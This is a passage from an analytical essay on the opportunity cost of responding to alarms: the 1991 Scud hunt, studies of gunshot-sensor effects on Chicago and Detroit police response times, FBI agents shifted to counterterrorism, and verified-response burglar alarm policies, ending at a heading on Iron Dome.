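Published totals for the Scud hunt count different things, ranging from about 1,500 strikes to almost 5,000 planned sorties. Kipphut counts about 4,750 planned sorties, or 4 percent of all those the coalition scheduled. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992) gives 2,493 sorties flown. The Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993), part of a study commissioned by the U.S. Air Force, counts about 1,460 strikes on missile targets. According to the survey, the higher figure of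 about 2,500 includes about 1,000 sorties by patrols that found no Scuds and bombed something else.

The survey's breakdown of these strikes makes a rough counterfactual count possible.

| Part of the effort | Approximate number | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Missile factories and other infrastructure | 440 strikes | None, since destroying them was already a war aim |
| Fixed launch sites and suspected hiding places | 700 strikes | Other targets, though some of these strikes were in the original plan |
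| Reported mobile launchers | 215 strikes | Other targets |
| Patrols that bombed something else | 1,000 sorties | A better target than the one they found |

The patrols still dropped their bombs on Iraqi targets, so their opportunity cost was the difference in value between the target a pilot happened to find and the one planners would have assigned. If the targets pilots found were worth half as much on average, and every strike outside the missile industry displaced an equally useful one elsewhere, the hunt's total opportunity cost would have been equivalent to about 1,500 strikes, or 3 percent of the coalition's 55,075 offensive sorties.

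This probably overstates the useful work lost. Kipphut writes that the hunt drew many sorties away from other missions, but that the coalition had enough aircraft to accomplish them anyway. Without the hunt, many of those sorties would probably have gone to Iraq's ground forces and airfields, the only targets that received more sorties than the Scuds. Both were already under heavy attack, so the least valuable of the additional strikes might have added little. Kipphut warns that the hunt could have done much more damage to the war effort if the United States had gone to war sooner, with fewer aircraft in place.

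An average over all aircraft can also hide how heavily the hunt drew on a scarce type. The hunt took nearly 20 percent of the sorties flown by the F-15E, one of the coalition's best aircraft for finding and bombing targets at night. Iraq had unusually bad weather that winter, and an F-15E on patrol might have had no good use elsewhere on a cloudy night, though it could have done serious damage to the Iraqi army on a clear one. A full count would therefore go through the war night by night, as the Strategic Bombing Survey did for Germany.

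### Launchers claimed and launchers destroyed

Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey couldn't confirm any of them. Most of the claims seem to have come from attacks on decoys, fuel trucks and other vehicles. United Nations inspectors on the ground later couldn't tell the best decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

The number of launchers limits how many claims could have been right. Iraq probably began the war with no more than about 36, and the inspectors accounted for 19 afterwards. Aircraft could therefore have destroyed at most about 17, so no more than about one claim in five was correct, and possibly none were.

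Pilots rarely had time to attack even when they knew that a missile had just taken off. They saw 42 launches but dropped bombs in only 8 cases. A launcher could travel five miles in ten minutes, which left an area of 78 square miles to search. In tests before the war, even crews with precise coordinates found that a parked launcher was "virtually impossible to find" if its missile wasn't upright.

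The same problem has continued. In May 2026, the Washington Post reported a CIA assessment that Iran still had about 75 percent of its mobile launchers after weeks of American and Israeli bombing. As secretaryrofdefenserock points out, the number of sorties flown against the launchers isn't public, so it is impossible to know whether the bombing failed or few sorties were flown. Without that number, it is also impossible to estimate how many other missions the hunt displaced.

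### Fewer launches and Israel's restraint

The number of launchers destroyed is a poor measure of the hunt's benefit, because the patrols could have made Iraqi crews more cautious even without destroying launchers. GulfLINK (1996), a collection of declassified U.S. military documents, credits the hunt with cutting launches from five a day in the first ten days to one a day in the last 33. If the early rate had continued, Iraq would have fired about 120 more missiles.

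But there is no good reason to assume that Iraq could or would have kept up its opening rate. The Gulf War Air Power Survey instead compares the 1991 launches with Iraq's missile attacks on Iranian cities in 1988, when Iraq faced no concerted air attack on its launchers. Iraq's weekly rate was about 35 percent lower in 1991, which implies about 50 fewer missiles over the war. This comparison is also weak, since Iraq had different aims in 1991 and may have been saving missiles. Launches rose again in the last two weeks even though the patrols continued. The deadliest attack came on 25 February, when a Scud killed 28 people at an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

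Fifty small and inaccurate missiles would have done limited physical damage. The main purpose of the hunt was to keep Israel out of the war. An Israeli counterattack would probably have crossed Saudi or Jordanian airspace, and American leaders feared that the coalition's Arab members would leave if they found themselves on the same side as Israel. The harm to be prevented was therefore much larger than what the missiles could do by themselves, and the sum becomes:

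expected benefit = reduction in the chance that Israel attacks × harm if it does

For example, if an Israeli attack would have harmed the coalition as much as losing 30,000 strikes, giving up 1,500 strikes for the hunt would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an attack by more than 5 percentage points. Nobody can measure that reduction with any confidence. Israel stayed out, but the United States also sent it Patriot air-defence missiles, shared intelligence and put heavy diplomatic pressure on its government. Kipphut believes the patrols mattered, because Israel held back only after the United States had kept aircraft over the launch areas day and night and let Israel suggest targets.

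If the main benefit of the Scud hunt was reassuring Israel, the hunt could succeed without destroying a launcher, as long as Israeli leaders saw a serious effort. But a smaller hunt might have reassured them just as well, in which case the extra patrols had an opportunity cost and no political benefit. To judge how large the hunt should be, a commander would have needed to know how Israel would react to 50 sorties a day instead of 100, which is much harder to estimate than what the other 50 could have bombed.

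## Measuring what police gave up to answer gunshot sensors and terrorism leads

Police records show how long urgent callers waited before and after officers started responding to a new kind of alarm. The opportunity cost can therefore be measured more directly than it can for bombers, where historians have to judge where a plane would have gone if there had been no launch sites to attack.

### Difference-in-differences

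**Difference-in-differences** is a method that compares the change in places that adopted something with the change over the same time in places that did not. Suppose only one of two police districts gets gunshot sensors, and the average wait for an officer changes like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with sensors | 240 seconds | 330 seconds | +90 |
| District without sensors | 250 seconds | 275 seconds | +25 |

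Waits rose by 90 seconds where there were sensors, but they also rose by 25 seconds where there were none, perhaps because the whole city was short of officers. Subtracting those 25 seconds, which a simple before-and-after comparison would include, leaves an estimated 65 seconds due to the sensors.

The method assumes that waits in the first district would also have risen by 25 seconds without sensors, though the two districts can start at different levels. Researchers can't test this parallel-trends assumption directly, because no district can both have sensors and not have them. They can only check whether waits in the two districts moved together before the first one got sensors.

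Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, applied the method to Chicago, where 12 of the 22 police districts got ShotSpotter between January 2017 and May 2018, starting with the most violent. The data cover about 3.6 million 911 calls from 2016 to 2022. All were "Priority 1" calls, which involve a possible imminent threat of death, injury or major property loss. ShotSpotter alerts have the same priority and go to the same officers, but the researchers excluded the alerts when measuring response times.

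In a 2024 draft, Topper and Ferrazares set out the regression, which in words is:

response time = β × sensors active + call type + district + date + hour of day + error

"Sensors active" is 1 if the district had working sensors at the time of the call and 0 if it didn't. The next four terms adjust for the kind of emergency, lasting differences between districts, anything that affected the whole city on a given date, and the time of day. β is the average difference, in seconds, associated with having sensors after these adjustments.

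| Outcome for Priority 1 calls | Average | Change with sensors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from call to dispatch | 4.7 minutes | +64 seconds (23%) | 20 to 108 seconds |
| Time from call to arrival | 12.8 minutes | +103 seconds (13%) | 47 to 160 seconds |
| Chance of an arrest | 2.5% | −0.23 percentage points (−9%) | −0.36 to −0.10 points |

These figures come from the draft. In the published version, the dispatch delay is 22 percent, the other two percentages are unchanged, and the results are described as applying to calls unrelated to gunfire. Topper and Ferrazares round the arrival delay to two minutes, though 103 seconds is about 1.7 minutes.

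The 9 percent drop in arrests amounts to only about one fewer arrest for every 440 urgent calls. Officers also reported slightly more often that they had found nobody at the scene, which fits with their arriving later.

The estimated fall in arrests was almost the same for gun-related calls (0.21 points) as for others (0.23 points). The fall for gun-related calls was not statistically significant, but there were only a tenth as many of these calls, so the estimate was much less certain. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence for the draft's suggestion that sensors may have helped officers at gun-related calls. The draft also reports a larger and significant fall for these calls using another estimation method.

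### How well the Chicago result holds up

Topper and Ferrazares compared the two groups of districts month by month and saw no sign that response times were diverging in the year before the sensors arrived. They also tested how much the groups' trends could differ before the results lost statistical significance. The dispatch delay stays significant if the slope of the difference between the groups changes by up to 0.2 seconds each month. A slope that increased by that much every month would add about a minute to the difference over two years. The arrival delay stays significant with a monthly change of 0.5 seconds.

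The delays took several months to appear. The researchers attribute this to the number of alerts, which was low at first and much higher later, partly because shootings rose from 2020. Leaving out 2020 made little difference.

When districts get sensors at different times, an ordinary regression compares the later ones partly with districts that already have sensors. If delays in those early districts are still growing, the regression subtracts some of that growth and underestimates the effect. A method that avoids these comparisons gave somewhat longer delays, of 72 seconds to dispatch and 121 seconds to arrival.

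At nearly the same time, Chicago opened centres in its police districts that gave officers crime forecasts and other data. They opened on average 73 days before the sensors started, but in one district the gap was only three days. Most districts without sensors eventually got a centre too, which helps to separate the two effects. Adjusting for the centres raised the estimated dispatch delay to 75 seconds, so the centres are unlikely to have caused the delay.

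The study has more serious weaknesses. It covers only 22 districts, and having 3.6 million calls doesn't make up for that, because whatever slows one call in a district tends to slow the others too. Topper and Ferrazares allowed for this, and removing any single district didn't overturn the result. But when they removed all ten districts that never had sensors, the estimates stayed positive but became too imprecise to rule out no effect. This is unsurprising, since every remaining district had sensors from May 2018, leaving none without them for comparison. The finding therefore relies heavily on comparing Chicago's South and West Sides with less violent parts of the city over several years.

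About 45 percent of arrival times are missing because officers often don't report their arrival. That share seems to have risen by about four percentage points in districts with sensors. The researchers argue that rushed officers skip the report, which would mean that the missing arrivals are late ones and the true delay is longer. But they also think officers often skip it because something at the scene needs immediate attention, which could be more common when they arrive quickly. South Side Weekly quoted a similar concern about other Chicago figures comparing responses to alerts with responses to 911 calls. The dispatch times have no such gaps, so the one-minute delay in dispatch is better supported than the two-minute delay in arrival.

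### Whether the alerts caused the delay

In the data, delays are longest when alerts are frequent or officers are scarce, which is consistent with alerts slowing other responses by occupying officers.

| Condition | Added time to dispatch | Added time to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 64 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Days with more officers than the district's median | 35 seconds | 60 seconds |
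| Days with fewer officers than the median | 85 seconds | 138 seconds |
| Each extra alert in a district that day | 6 seconds | 8 seconds |

The arrival delay was also close to zero between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when there were the fewest alerts, and almost three minutes between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m.

Neither test is conclusive. The estimates for well-staffed and short-staffed days both have wide margins of error, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The per-alert figure comes from comparing days within the districts that had sensors. Days with more gunfire may also have more stabbings and fights, and the regression doesn't adjust for how busy the district was that day, so some of the six seconds could come from other violence.

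The per-alert figure also provides a check on the main one. Districts with sensors averaged about six alerts a day, which at six seconds each accounts for about 36 of the 64 seconds. Either the delay doesn't rise linearly with the number of alerts, or something else was also slowing dispatch in those districts.

Chicago had about 70 gunshot alerts a day. Officers spent an average of 20 minutes at each, and later records show that dispatchers sent three or four officers. Topper and Ferrazares put the total at about 75 officer-hours a day, compared with 23 if only one officer had gone each time. Neither figure includes travel. The total covers all the time officers spent at alerts, whether or not they would otherwise have been doing other police work. Delays to other callers are evidence that some of that time was taken from other calls.

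### How a small number of alerts could matter

City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) objects that alerts are too few to affect response times much. In 2024, Chicago police received 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls a month, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 alerts with no accompanying 911 call.

The queueing model partly explains how a small number of alerts can slow dispatch a great deal when officers are already busy. If ten officers are busy 80 percent of the time, 2.5 percent more work raises the average wait by about 24 percent, which is close to the delay in Chicago.

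But the 75 officer-hours may have added less than 2.5 percent to officers' work. Chicago's districts averaged 1,278 officer-hours a day, or about 15,300 for the 12 districts with sensors, so alerts took up only 0.5 percent of the time on duty. If all those officers could answer urgent calls and were busy 80 percent of the time, the model would predict a delay of about 5 percent. It would predict the full 23 percent if only about a quarter of the hours belonged to officers whom dispatchers could send. That is possible, because dispatchers look first for a car that patrols the immediate area, and alerts are most frequent in the evening and at night. Still, City Journal's objection is a reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

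The same arithmetic casts doubt on the draft's estimate that Chicago would need 36 percent more officers to remove the arrival delay. That would mean 58 more officers per district each day, or nearly 700 across the 12 districts, to replace fewer than ten eight-hour shifts of officer time. The estimate assumes that each extra officer saves 1.78 seconds, based on a comparison of days with more and fewer officers. If commanders put more officers on duty when they expect trouble, that comparison greatly understates how much time each extra officer saves.

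A more useful measure is the delay each alert imposes on other people. At the city's average rate, the 12 districts handle about 770 Priority 1 calls a day. A delay of 103 seconds on each call adds up to 22 hours a day, or 19 minutes per alert. The estimate that each extra alert adds 8 seconds per call gives about 9 minutes. Answering an alert is worthwhile if the expected benefit is greater than the harm from 9 to 19 minutes of delay, spread over the district's urgent callers that day. This calculation leaves out less urgent callers, who also waited longer.

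### Faster to gunfire, slower to everything else

SoundThinking, which makes the sensors, defends them with a different measurement, the response time to gunfire. Its *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites several studies in which police arrived sooner after an alert than after a 911 call. In the Durham trial, Cook and Soliman found that the median police response time fell by 1.2 minutes. But an alert that brings officers to a shooting sooner can also make someone across the district wait longer for help with a burglar in the house. A study that measures only one of these effects can't show whether the city gained overall.

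In the draft, police took 69 seconds longer to arrive at emergency medical calls in districts with sensors. Under Chicago's rules, ambulance crews are to wait for police if their own safety could be at risk, so the delay may have held up treatment in cases where crews waited.

Topper and Ferrazares found no lasting change in the number of gun victims, gun arrests or solved gun crimes. But sensors could save lives without preventing any shootings, if police reach the wounded sooner. *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026) describes a working paper covering more than 41,000 Chicago shooting victims, which estimated that the sensors may have prevented about 49 deaths a year. The researchers compared victims in areas with sensors to victims in nearby areas without them, and cautioned that the result was not conclusive.

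If both Chicago estimates are right, the sensors saved one life for every 5,700 urgent calls that police reached 103 seconds late (770 calls a day is about 281,000 a year, divided by 49 lives). The sensors would then have caused more deaths than they prevented if such a delay killed more than one caller in 5,700. Nobody knows how often such a delay is fatal. Most urgent calls don't involve anyone close to death, but in a few, a minute and a half determines whether someone survives.

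### Two studies of Detroit

Detroit put gunshot sensors in several areas in March 2021 and in more from October 2022. In *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the first areas with the later ones before the later ones had sensors. This comparison is sensible because the police wanted sensors in both groups, so the two are probably more alike than Chicago's districts are.

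Gunshot-related calls for service rose by 322 percent, so police had more than four reports for every one they would otherwise have had. Davis and colleagues found no significant change in police travel time. This may still be consistent with the Chicago result, because travel time normally starts when a dispatcher sends an officer and so excludes the wait for an officer to become free, which accounted for 64 of Chicago's 103 seconds. The remaining 39 seconds would be an increase of about 8 percent in Chicago's average travel time. Whether the Detroit study could have detected an increase that small depends on its margin of error.

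Detroit's delay could be small or hard to see for two other reasons. Priority 1 calls unrelated to gunshots fell by 10.4 percent in the areas with sensors, which would have freed some officers to answer alerts. If the drop was a coincidence or a change in how dispatchers classified calls, the comparison would be harder to interpret. And if officers from neighbouring areas helped with the alerts, response times would have worsened in the comparison areas too, so subtracting one change from the other would hide part of the effect. In Chicago, officers rarely leave their own district, and Topper and Ferrazares found no significant delay in districts bordering those with sensors.

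*Causal Analysis of an Acoustic Gunshot Detection System* (Kinsman, Chaaban and colleagues, 2026) covers the same first group of areas. Two of the researchers, Wong and Ramjee, told The Conversation (2026) that they found no difference in officer response times. They also found that 911 calls reporting gunshots fell by 47 percent, then returned to their earlier level after about a year. This doesn't conflict with the 322 percent increase if, as seems likely, Davis and colleagues counted sensor alerts as well as calls from residents.

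| | Davis and colleagues | Kinsman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2017 to October 2022 | February 2018 to November 2022 |
| Response measure | Travel time | Officer response time |
| Result for that measure | No significant change | No difference found |
| Reports of gunfire | All gunshot-related calls up 322% | 911 calls down 47% at first, then back to normal |

Of the 5,853 alerts in Kinsman and colleagues' data, 798 led police to recover a gun, but only two led to an arrest. The gap may mean that the records didn't link later arrests to the alerts. In Chicago, about 2.2 percent of alerts led to an arrest, and the researchers there warned that a visit may have benefits other than an arrest. Ramjee told Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) that more data on ambulance response times and what happened to victims could have made the study more conclusive.

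The two null results from Detroit are some evidence against a long delay. If alerts had added several minutes to every response, at least one of the studies would probably have detected it. But a result that isn't statistically significant can be compatible with a delay of a minute. VerBruggen (2025), reviewing the research on whether sensors reduce crime, similarly notes that many of the studies have margins of error too wide to rule out a small benefit.

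### Comparing summer with winter

Chicago turned its sensors off in September 2024, which let researchers check whether the delays would go away. In May 2026 the UChicago Justice Project published *Chicago After Shotspotter*, a map of response times to urgent calls that did not involve gunshots. It reported that police were responding 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost their sensors. Robert Vargas, who leads the project, told WTTW News in *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) that it was "clear" ShotSpotter had wasted officers' time.

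The 4.2-minute improvement is the difference between the six months before the shutdown and the six months after it, roughly spring and summer versus autumn and winter. Chicago gets fewer urgent calls in cold weather, so police would have responded faster even without the shutdown. Response times also improved by about two minutes in police beats (the small areas that make up a district) that had never had sensors.

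Subtracting that improvement leaves about 2.2 minutes, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of the seasons. As City Journal pointed out, the change from summer to winter has a bigger effect in high-crime areas, which are the ones that had sensors. The parallel-trends assumption therefore fails even if nothing else changed.

The project also compared January to September 2024 with the same months of 2025, which deals with the seasons much better.

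| Comparison | Improvement in beats that had sensors | Improvement in beats that never did | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.2 minutes | About 2 minutes | About 2.2 minutes |
| January to September, 2024 and 2025 | 2.36 minutes | 1.10 minutes | 1.26 minutes |

Comparing matching months cuts the estimate by more than 40 percent, to less than a third of the headline figure. SoundThinking claims that an honest year-over-year comparison would show almost no effect. The project's comparison of matching months doesn't support that claim, though it covers different months from the ones the company proposed.

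Even 1.26 minutes may have little to do with the sensors. If falling crime had cut response times by 15 percent across the city, a beat where police used to take 16 minutes would have improved by 2.4 minutes, and one where they took 7 minutes would have improved by about 1.1. Those changes almost exactly match what happened, and they would have occurred without any effect from the sensors. A researcher could check this explanation by comparing percentage changes instead of minutes, and by looking at whether response times in the two groups of beats had moved together over several earlier years.

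The figure is similar in size to the 1.7 minutes that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors arrived, and it is in the direction their result would predict. This support is weak because the map has no margins of error. Vargas later acknowledged that the work was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

Chicago may soon be able to produce better evidence. In November 2026, voters backed the return of gunshot detection, and the mayor was preparing to test a possible replacement, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The city council then ordered the administration to award a contract within 30 days or explain why not, according to FOX Chicago's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*. If the city randomly chose which districts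 got the new sensors first, the violent districts would no longer all be in one group. The lottery should assign whole districts, because officers move between beats. With 22 districts, the answer would still be imprecise but much harder to dispute.

### FBI agents moved from fraud to terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) moved agents from ordinary crime to counterterrorism. In *The Effectiveness of White-Collar Crime Enforcement*, Nguyen (2021) used difference-in-differences to estimate how this affected the work they left.

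Every FBI field office was affected, so Nguyen had no unaffected group for comparison and instead compared offices that shifted a lot towards counterterrorism with offices that shifted less. Nguyen measured exposure by the size of the local Muslim population, because offices in areas with larger Muslim populations shifted more. This measure reflects where the FBI decided to look for terrorists, which may have had little to do with where any terrorists were.

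White-collar referrals for prosecution fell more at the offices that shifted most, and wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions rose more in their areas. The fall in referrals alone could mean that there was less fraud to investigate, and the rise in fraud alone could have had causes unconnected with the FBI. Together, the two findings suggest that some people committed fraud because they were less likely to be caught.

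This study comes closer than the Chicago study to measuring opportunity cost because it measures harm rather than delay. Investigations that agents never open don't appear in any queue, and the victims may not learn for years that they lost money.

The parallel-trends assumption is harder to defend here. Large Muslim communities are often in big cities, which are also centres of finance. The technology-stock crash and the accounting scandals at companies such as Enron happened in the same few years and could have changed both the amount of fraud in those cities and the effort to find it. A convincing test has to show that fraud followed similar trends in both groups of areas before 2001, and that the result doesn't depend on New York.

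Nguyen's estimate also covers the whole shift to counterterrorism, including work on real threats, so it can't show how much fraud resulted from chasing false leads. Whether the shift was a mistake depends on how many attacks the reassigned agents prevented, which the estimate doesn't measure.

### How few surveillance tips proved useful

After the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect communications without court orders, and the agency sent tips from the programme to the FBI. The *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by inspectors general from five agencies, contains some evidence on the quality of those tips. The government released it in redacted form in 2015.

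According to the report, the FBI examined a sample of the tips it received from 2001 to 2004 and found that 1.2 percent made a significant contribution. The standard was fairly generous, since a tip could count if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or develop an informant. The FBI later reviewed the leads from the warrantless wiretapping part of the programme between August 2004 and January 2006 and found that none had been useful.

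About 1.2 percent of the tips were useful, so agents investigated about 83 for each useful one. If checking a tip took a hypothetical average of 20 hours, agents would have spent nearly 1,700 hours per useful tip, or most of one agent's working year. That time would be well spent on a tip that stopped a bombing, but not on one that produced an informant who had no useful information.

If the FBI had checked 300 leads and found none useful, the true share of useful leads could still have been as high as 1 percent. But the two reviews make it unlikely that many of the tips were valuable. They can't be combined with Nguyen's estimate to calculate how much fraud bad tips caused, because the tips were only part of the counterterrorism work that took up agents' time.

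### A checklist for judging such studies

- Find out when the clock starts and stops. A study of delay should include the wait for someone to become free, and it should cover the people who didn't raise the alarm.
- Make sure that "before" and "after" cover the same months, and that the comparison group has similar seasonal swings.
- Look for at least a year of earlier data in which the two groups moved together, in percentages as well as minutes.
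- List what else changed at about the same time, including new software, new commanders and new ways of classifying calls.
- Ask whether the comparison group lost staff to the new alarms as well. If it did, the estimate is probably too low.
- Count the districts or offices, not the calls. A study of millions of calls in a handful of districts can still be imprecise.
- Check how many records are missing and whether that number changed when the alarms began.
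- Read the confidence interval before accepting that there was "no effect". It may include a delay large enough to matter.
- Multiply the effect of one alarm by the number of alarms. If the answer is far below the total effect, something else may be involved.
- Look for a measure of harm, such as deaths, unsolved crimes or money stolen, and for an estimate of what answering the alarms achieved.

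## Cutting the cost of false alarms without ignoring the threat

A police department whose officers spend too long on false alarms has at least six options besides answering every alarm or answering none, and it can combine them.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Check before sending anyone | Removes most false alarms for little work | Misses some real threats and delays help for the rest |
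| Give unverified alarms lower priority | Urgent callers wait less | Takes almost as many hours, and help may come too late |
| Answer only when staff are free | Uses time that has little other value | Leaves real threats unanswered on busy nights |
| Charge those who cause false alarms | Gives owners a reason to fix faulty equipment | Works only if someone identifiable is at fault |
| Add staff | Leaves no alarm unanswered | The new staff could have done other work |
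| Switch the detector off | Frees all the time | Loses the threats that nothing else would have found |

### A two-stage check

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are real, and each response takes an hour. A dispatcher first spends two minutes checking each alarm, perhaps by looking at a camera. The check passes 95 percent of real alarms and 10 percent of false ones.

| | Real alarms | False alarms | Hours |
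|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 100 | 900 | 33 |
| Passed and answered | 95 | 90 | 185 |
| Rejected | 5 | 810 | 0 |

Total work falls from 1,000 hours to about 218, and the share of answered alarms that are real threats rises from 10 to 51 percent, but the department misses five real threats.

Whether those five outweigh the 782 hours saved depends on H, the harm that answering one real alarm prevents, measured in hours of the work it displaces. The net benefit of each policy is:

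answer everything: 100H − 1,000

check first: 95H − 218

answer nothing: 0

Checking first is best when H is between about 2.3 and 156 hours. Below 2.3, even the alarms that pass the check aren't worth answering. Above 156, the five missed threats outweigh the time the check saves, so officers should answer every alarm. A burglary is probably in the middle range, and a credible report of a bomb in a school is well above it.

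H also depends on how much harm an officer could prevent by spending the hour elsewhere. If answering a real alarm prevents 50 units of harm and an hour spent elsewhere prevents 3, H is about 17 hours and the department should check first. On a very quiet night, when an hour spent elsewhere prevents only 0.2 units, H is 250 hours and officers should go to every alarm.

The check adds two minutes to the response to each of the 95 real threats that pass it. On a busy night, the shorter queue may save more time than that. An opponent who learns which threats the check misses can send more of that kind, so the miss rate may rise above 5 percent.

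Checking an alarm requires information the detector didn't have. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms* reports that when operators listened to live sound from the building before calling the police, 80 to 96 percent of the alarms they passed on were still false. Requiring operators to try at least two of the owner's phone numbers cut alarm calls to police by about 25 to 40 percent. But an owner who answers while on holiday can't know whether someone is breaking in.

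### Verified response in Salt Lake City

Under a policy called verified response, police don't go to a burglar alarm until someone has seen evidence of a break-in, either in person or on video. Alarm owners usually pay private guards to check. Police still respond directly to panic and robbery alarms, which a person sets off on purpose.

Salt Lake City, Utah, introduced the policy in December 2000. In *Verified Response*, the Salt Lake City Police Department estimates that the policy freed 8,482 officer-hours in its first year. This is a gross reduction in officers' time commitment, so it doesn't show how much other work they did with the time. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) uses the city's records to look for the effect on other police work.

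| | 1998 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2008 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police responses to alarms | 10,542 | 9,439 | 898 | 803 | 619 | 350 |
| Minutes from dispatch to arrival, most urgent calls | 10:03 | 12:04 | 11:12 | 5:32 | 4:39 | 6:08 |
| Burglaries | 2,831 | 2,169 | 2,209 | 2,512 | 2,022 | 1,727 |

They compared Salt Lake City with a "synthetic" city, an average of cities without the policy, weighted to resemble Salt Lake City before the change. By this comparison, the policy reduced alarm responses by 87 percent and burglaries by 26 percent. The researchers say their data are too limited to prove causation.

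The fall in alarm responses was too large and sudden for anything but the policy to explain much of it. The evidence that the policy reduced burglaries is much weaker. Burglaries from 2001 to 2016 averaged about 2,070 a year, only 4 percent below the 2000 figure. Most of the 26 percent gap therefore comes from a rise that the model predicted from other cities, mainly Evansville, Stockton and Orlando, but that didn't happen in Salt Lake City. The researchers had only three years of data from before the policy to match the cities on. The result is better evidence that the policy didn't cause the surge in burglaries its critics had feared than that it reduced burglaries.

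The change in response times is also hard to interpret. Alarm responses fell by 90 percent in 2001, but response times improved only slightly that year and much more the next. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the department took time to adapt. They also note that the region widened and rebuilt major highways during the period. On the other hand, the number of patrol officers fell by 17 percent in 2001, so even that year's small improvement may have been an achievement.

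Freeing officers should also shorten the wait for one to become available, which made up most of the delay in the Chicago study. That wait doesn't seem to have changed in Salt Lake City. The time from an urgent call to an officer's arrival fell from 20:12 minutes in 2000 to 12:54 in 2008, but subtracting the time after dispatch leaves about eight minutes in both years. The whole improvement therefore came from officers arriving sooner once dispatched. Having more free officers nearby could explain some of that, but so could better roads and the GPS units that patrol cars got from 2007.

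The police department's own figures are different again. Salt Lake City Police Department (2001) reported that response times for high-priority calls fell from five minutes to three, while its later summary gives an improvement of nearly one minute. All these figures suggest that responses became faster, but the size of the policy's effect is very uncertain.

### What verification misses and who pays for it

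Nobody seems to have measured how many real burglaries the guards missed. The number of valid alarms that police recorded in Salt Lake City fell from 64 in 2000 to 5 in 2001. *Evaluation of alternative policies to combat false emergency calls* (Blackstone, Buck and Hakim, 2005) attributes the fall to stricter reporting, because police used to record a possible burglary when they were in doubt. If the guards had instead failed to report the other 59, they would have missed most of the valid alarms. A city could find out by comparing later burglary reports from premises with alarms against the guards' calls.

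Verification also shifts work from police to guards, and the cost to alarm owners. A guard's visit cost about $35, compared with the police department's estimate of $60 for its own response. Guards typically arrived in 6 to 15 minutes, while police had taken an average of 40. Owners who had paid nothing for their first four false alarms each year now paid for guards, and the number of new alarm permits fell by 62 percent.

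Blackstone and colleagues estimate that the policy left the average alarm owner about $103 a year worse off, while everyone else gained about $9 each. Owners and alarm companies therefore had much more reason to lobby than the people who benefited, which helps explain why few cities have adopted the policy.

Dallas dropped verified response for businesses in 2007, when the city council overruled its police chief 11 to 4, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Dallas Repeals Verified Response Policy* (2007). The trade magazine SDM reported that some owners had gone to check their own alarms and found burglars inside, and that one owner shot and critically injured a suspect. A city that counts only the police hours it saves will overlook the risk of these confrontations.

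Newer versions of the policy require less verification where the stakes are higher. In April 2026, police around Moncton, Canada, stopped automatically answering unverified alarms, except at banks, pharmacies, gun shops and courts, according to Global News' *Moncton businesses concerned with RCMP's new alarm response policy*. Supervisors can also send officers to other alarms. The exceptions fit the arithmetic of the two-stage check, in which H can be high enough at some addresses to justify answering every alarm.

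### Priorities, fees and extra staff

Lowering the priority of alarms is the easiest change to make, but a department can still spend most of the same officer time and get little of the benefit. Officers who arrive 40 minutes after a burglary still spend about 20 minutes at the scene, and most burglars have left before they get there.

Alarms take less time from other police work if officers answer them only when they are free. Las Vegas broadcasts alarms over the police radio, and officers go if nothing more important is happening. Broomfield, Colorado, adopted verified response in 2004 but let officers answer alarms at quiet times, and false alarms fell by only 7 percent in two years. But many of those visits may not have kept officers from anything important, since a senior officer there said that the city had enough police.

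Charging for false alarms makes owners bear some of the cost they impose on others. In 1996 Toronto began charging alarm-monitoring companies 75 Canadian dollars for each false alarm, and police dispatches fell from 57,875 to 27,981 within a year. Some of the checking had moved to private guards, who were cheaper. But when the city raised the fee from $83.50 to $130 in 2010, reported alarms stayed at around 23,000 a year, and 97 percent of them were false, according to Blue Line's *Monitoring firms assess the move to verified response*. Toronto later switched to verified response. When Clearwater, Florida, raised its fee from $30 to $50, alarm calls fell by less than 6 percent.

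A large first fee may therefore achieve more than later increases. In August 2026, Reading, Pennsylvania, set a flat fee of $500 after firefighters answered about 300 needless alarms in three months, according to FireRescue1's *Pa. city approves $500 fee for false fire alarms* (2026). Fees can do little to reduce false alarms caused by fireworks or an enemy's decoys. They also cost money to administer, and some cities collect only about 60 percent of what alarm owners owe.

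Some cities refuse to respond to alarms if the owner hasn't paid or registered. Police in Sacramento, California, didn't go to a burglary at a restaurant because its $30 alarm permit had expired, according to CBS News' *Expired alarm permit leads to no police response during Sacramento restaurant burglary*. The owner said his cameras showed someone inside. A permit rule is a poor substitute for verifying the alarm, because an expired permit is almost no evidence of whether an alarm is real.

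Adding staff can sharply reduce delays. In the earlier queueing example with ten officers, alarms raised the average wait for an officer from 12 minutes to 19. An eleventh officer would cut it to about 7. But the opportunity cost remains, because the city could have spent that officer's salary on something else, or hired the officer and also checked the alarms.

### Iron Dome and rockets that will miss

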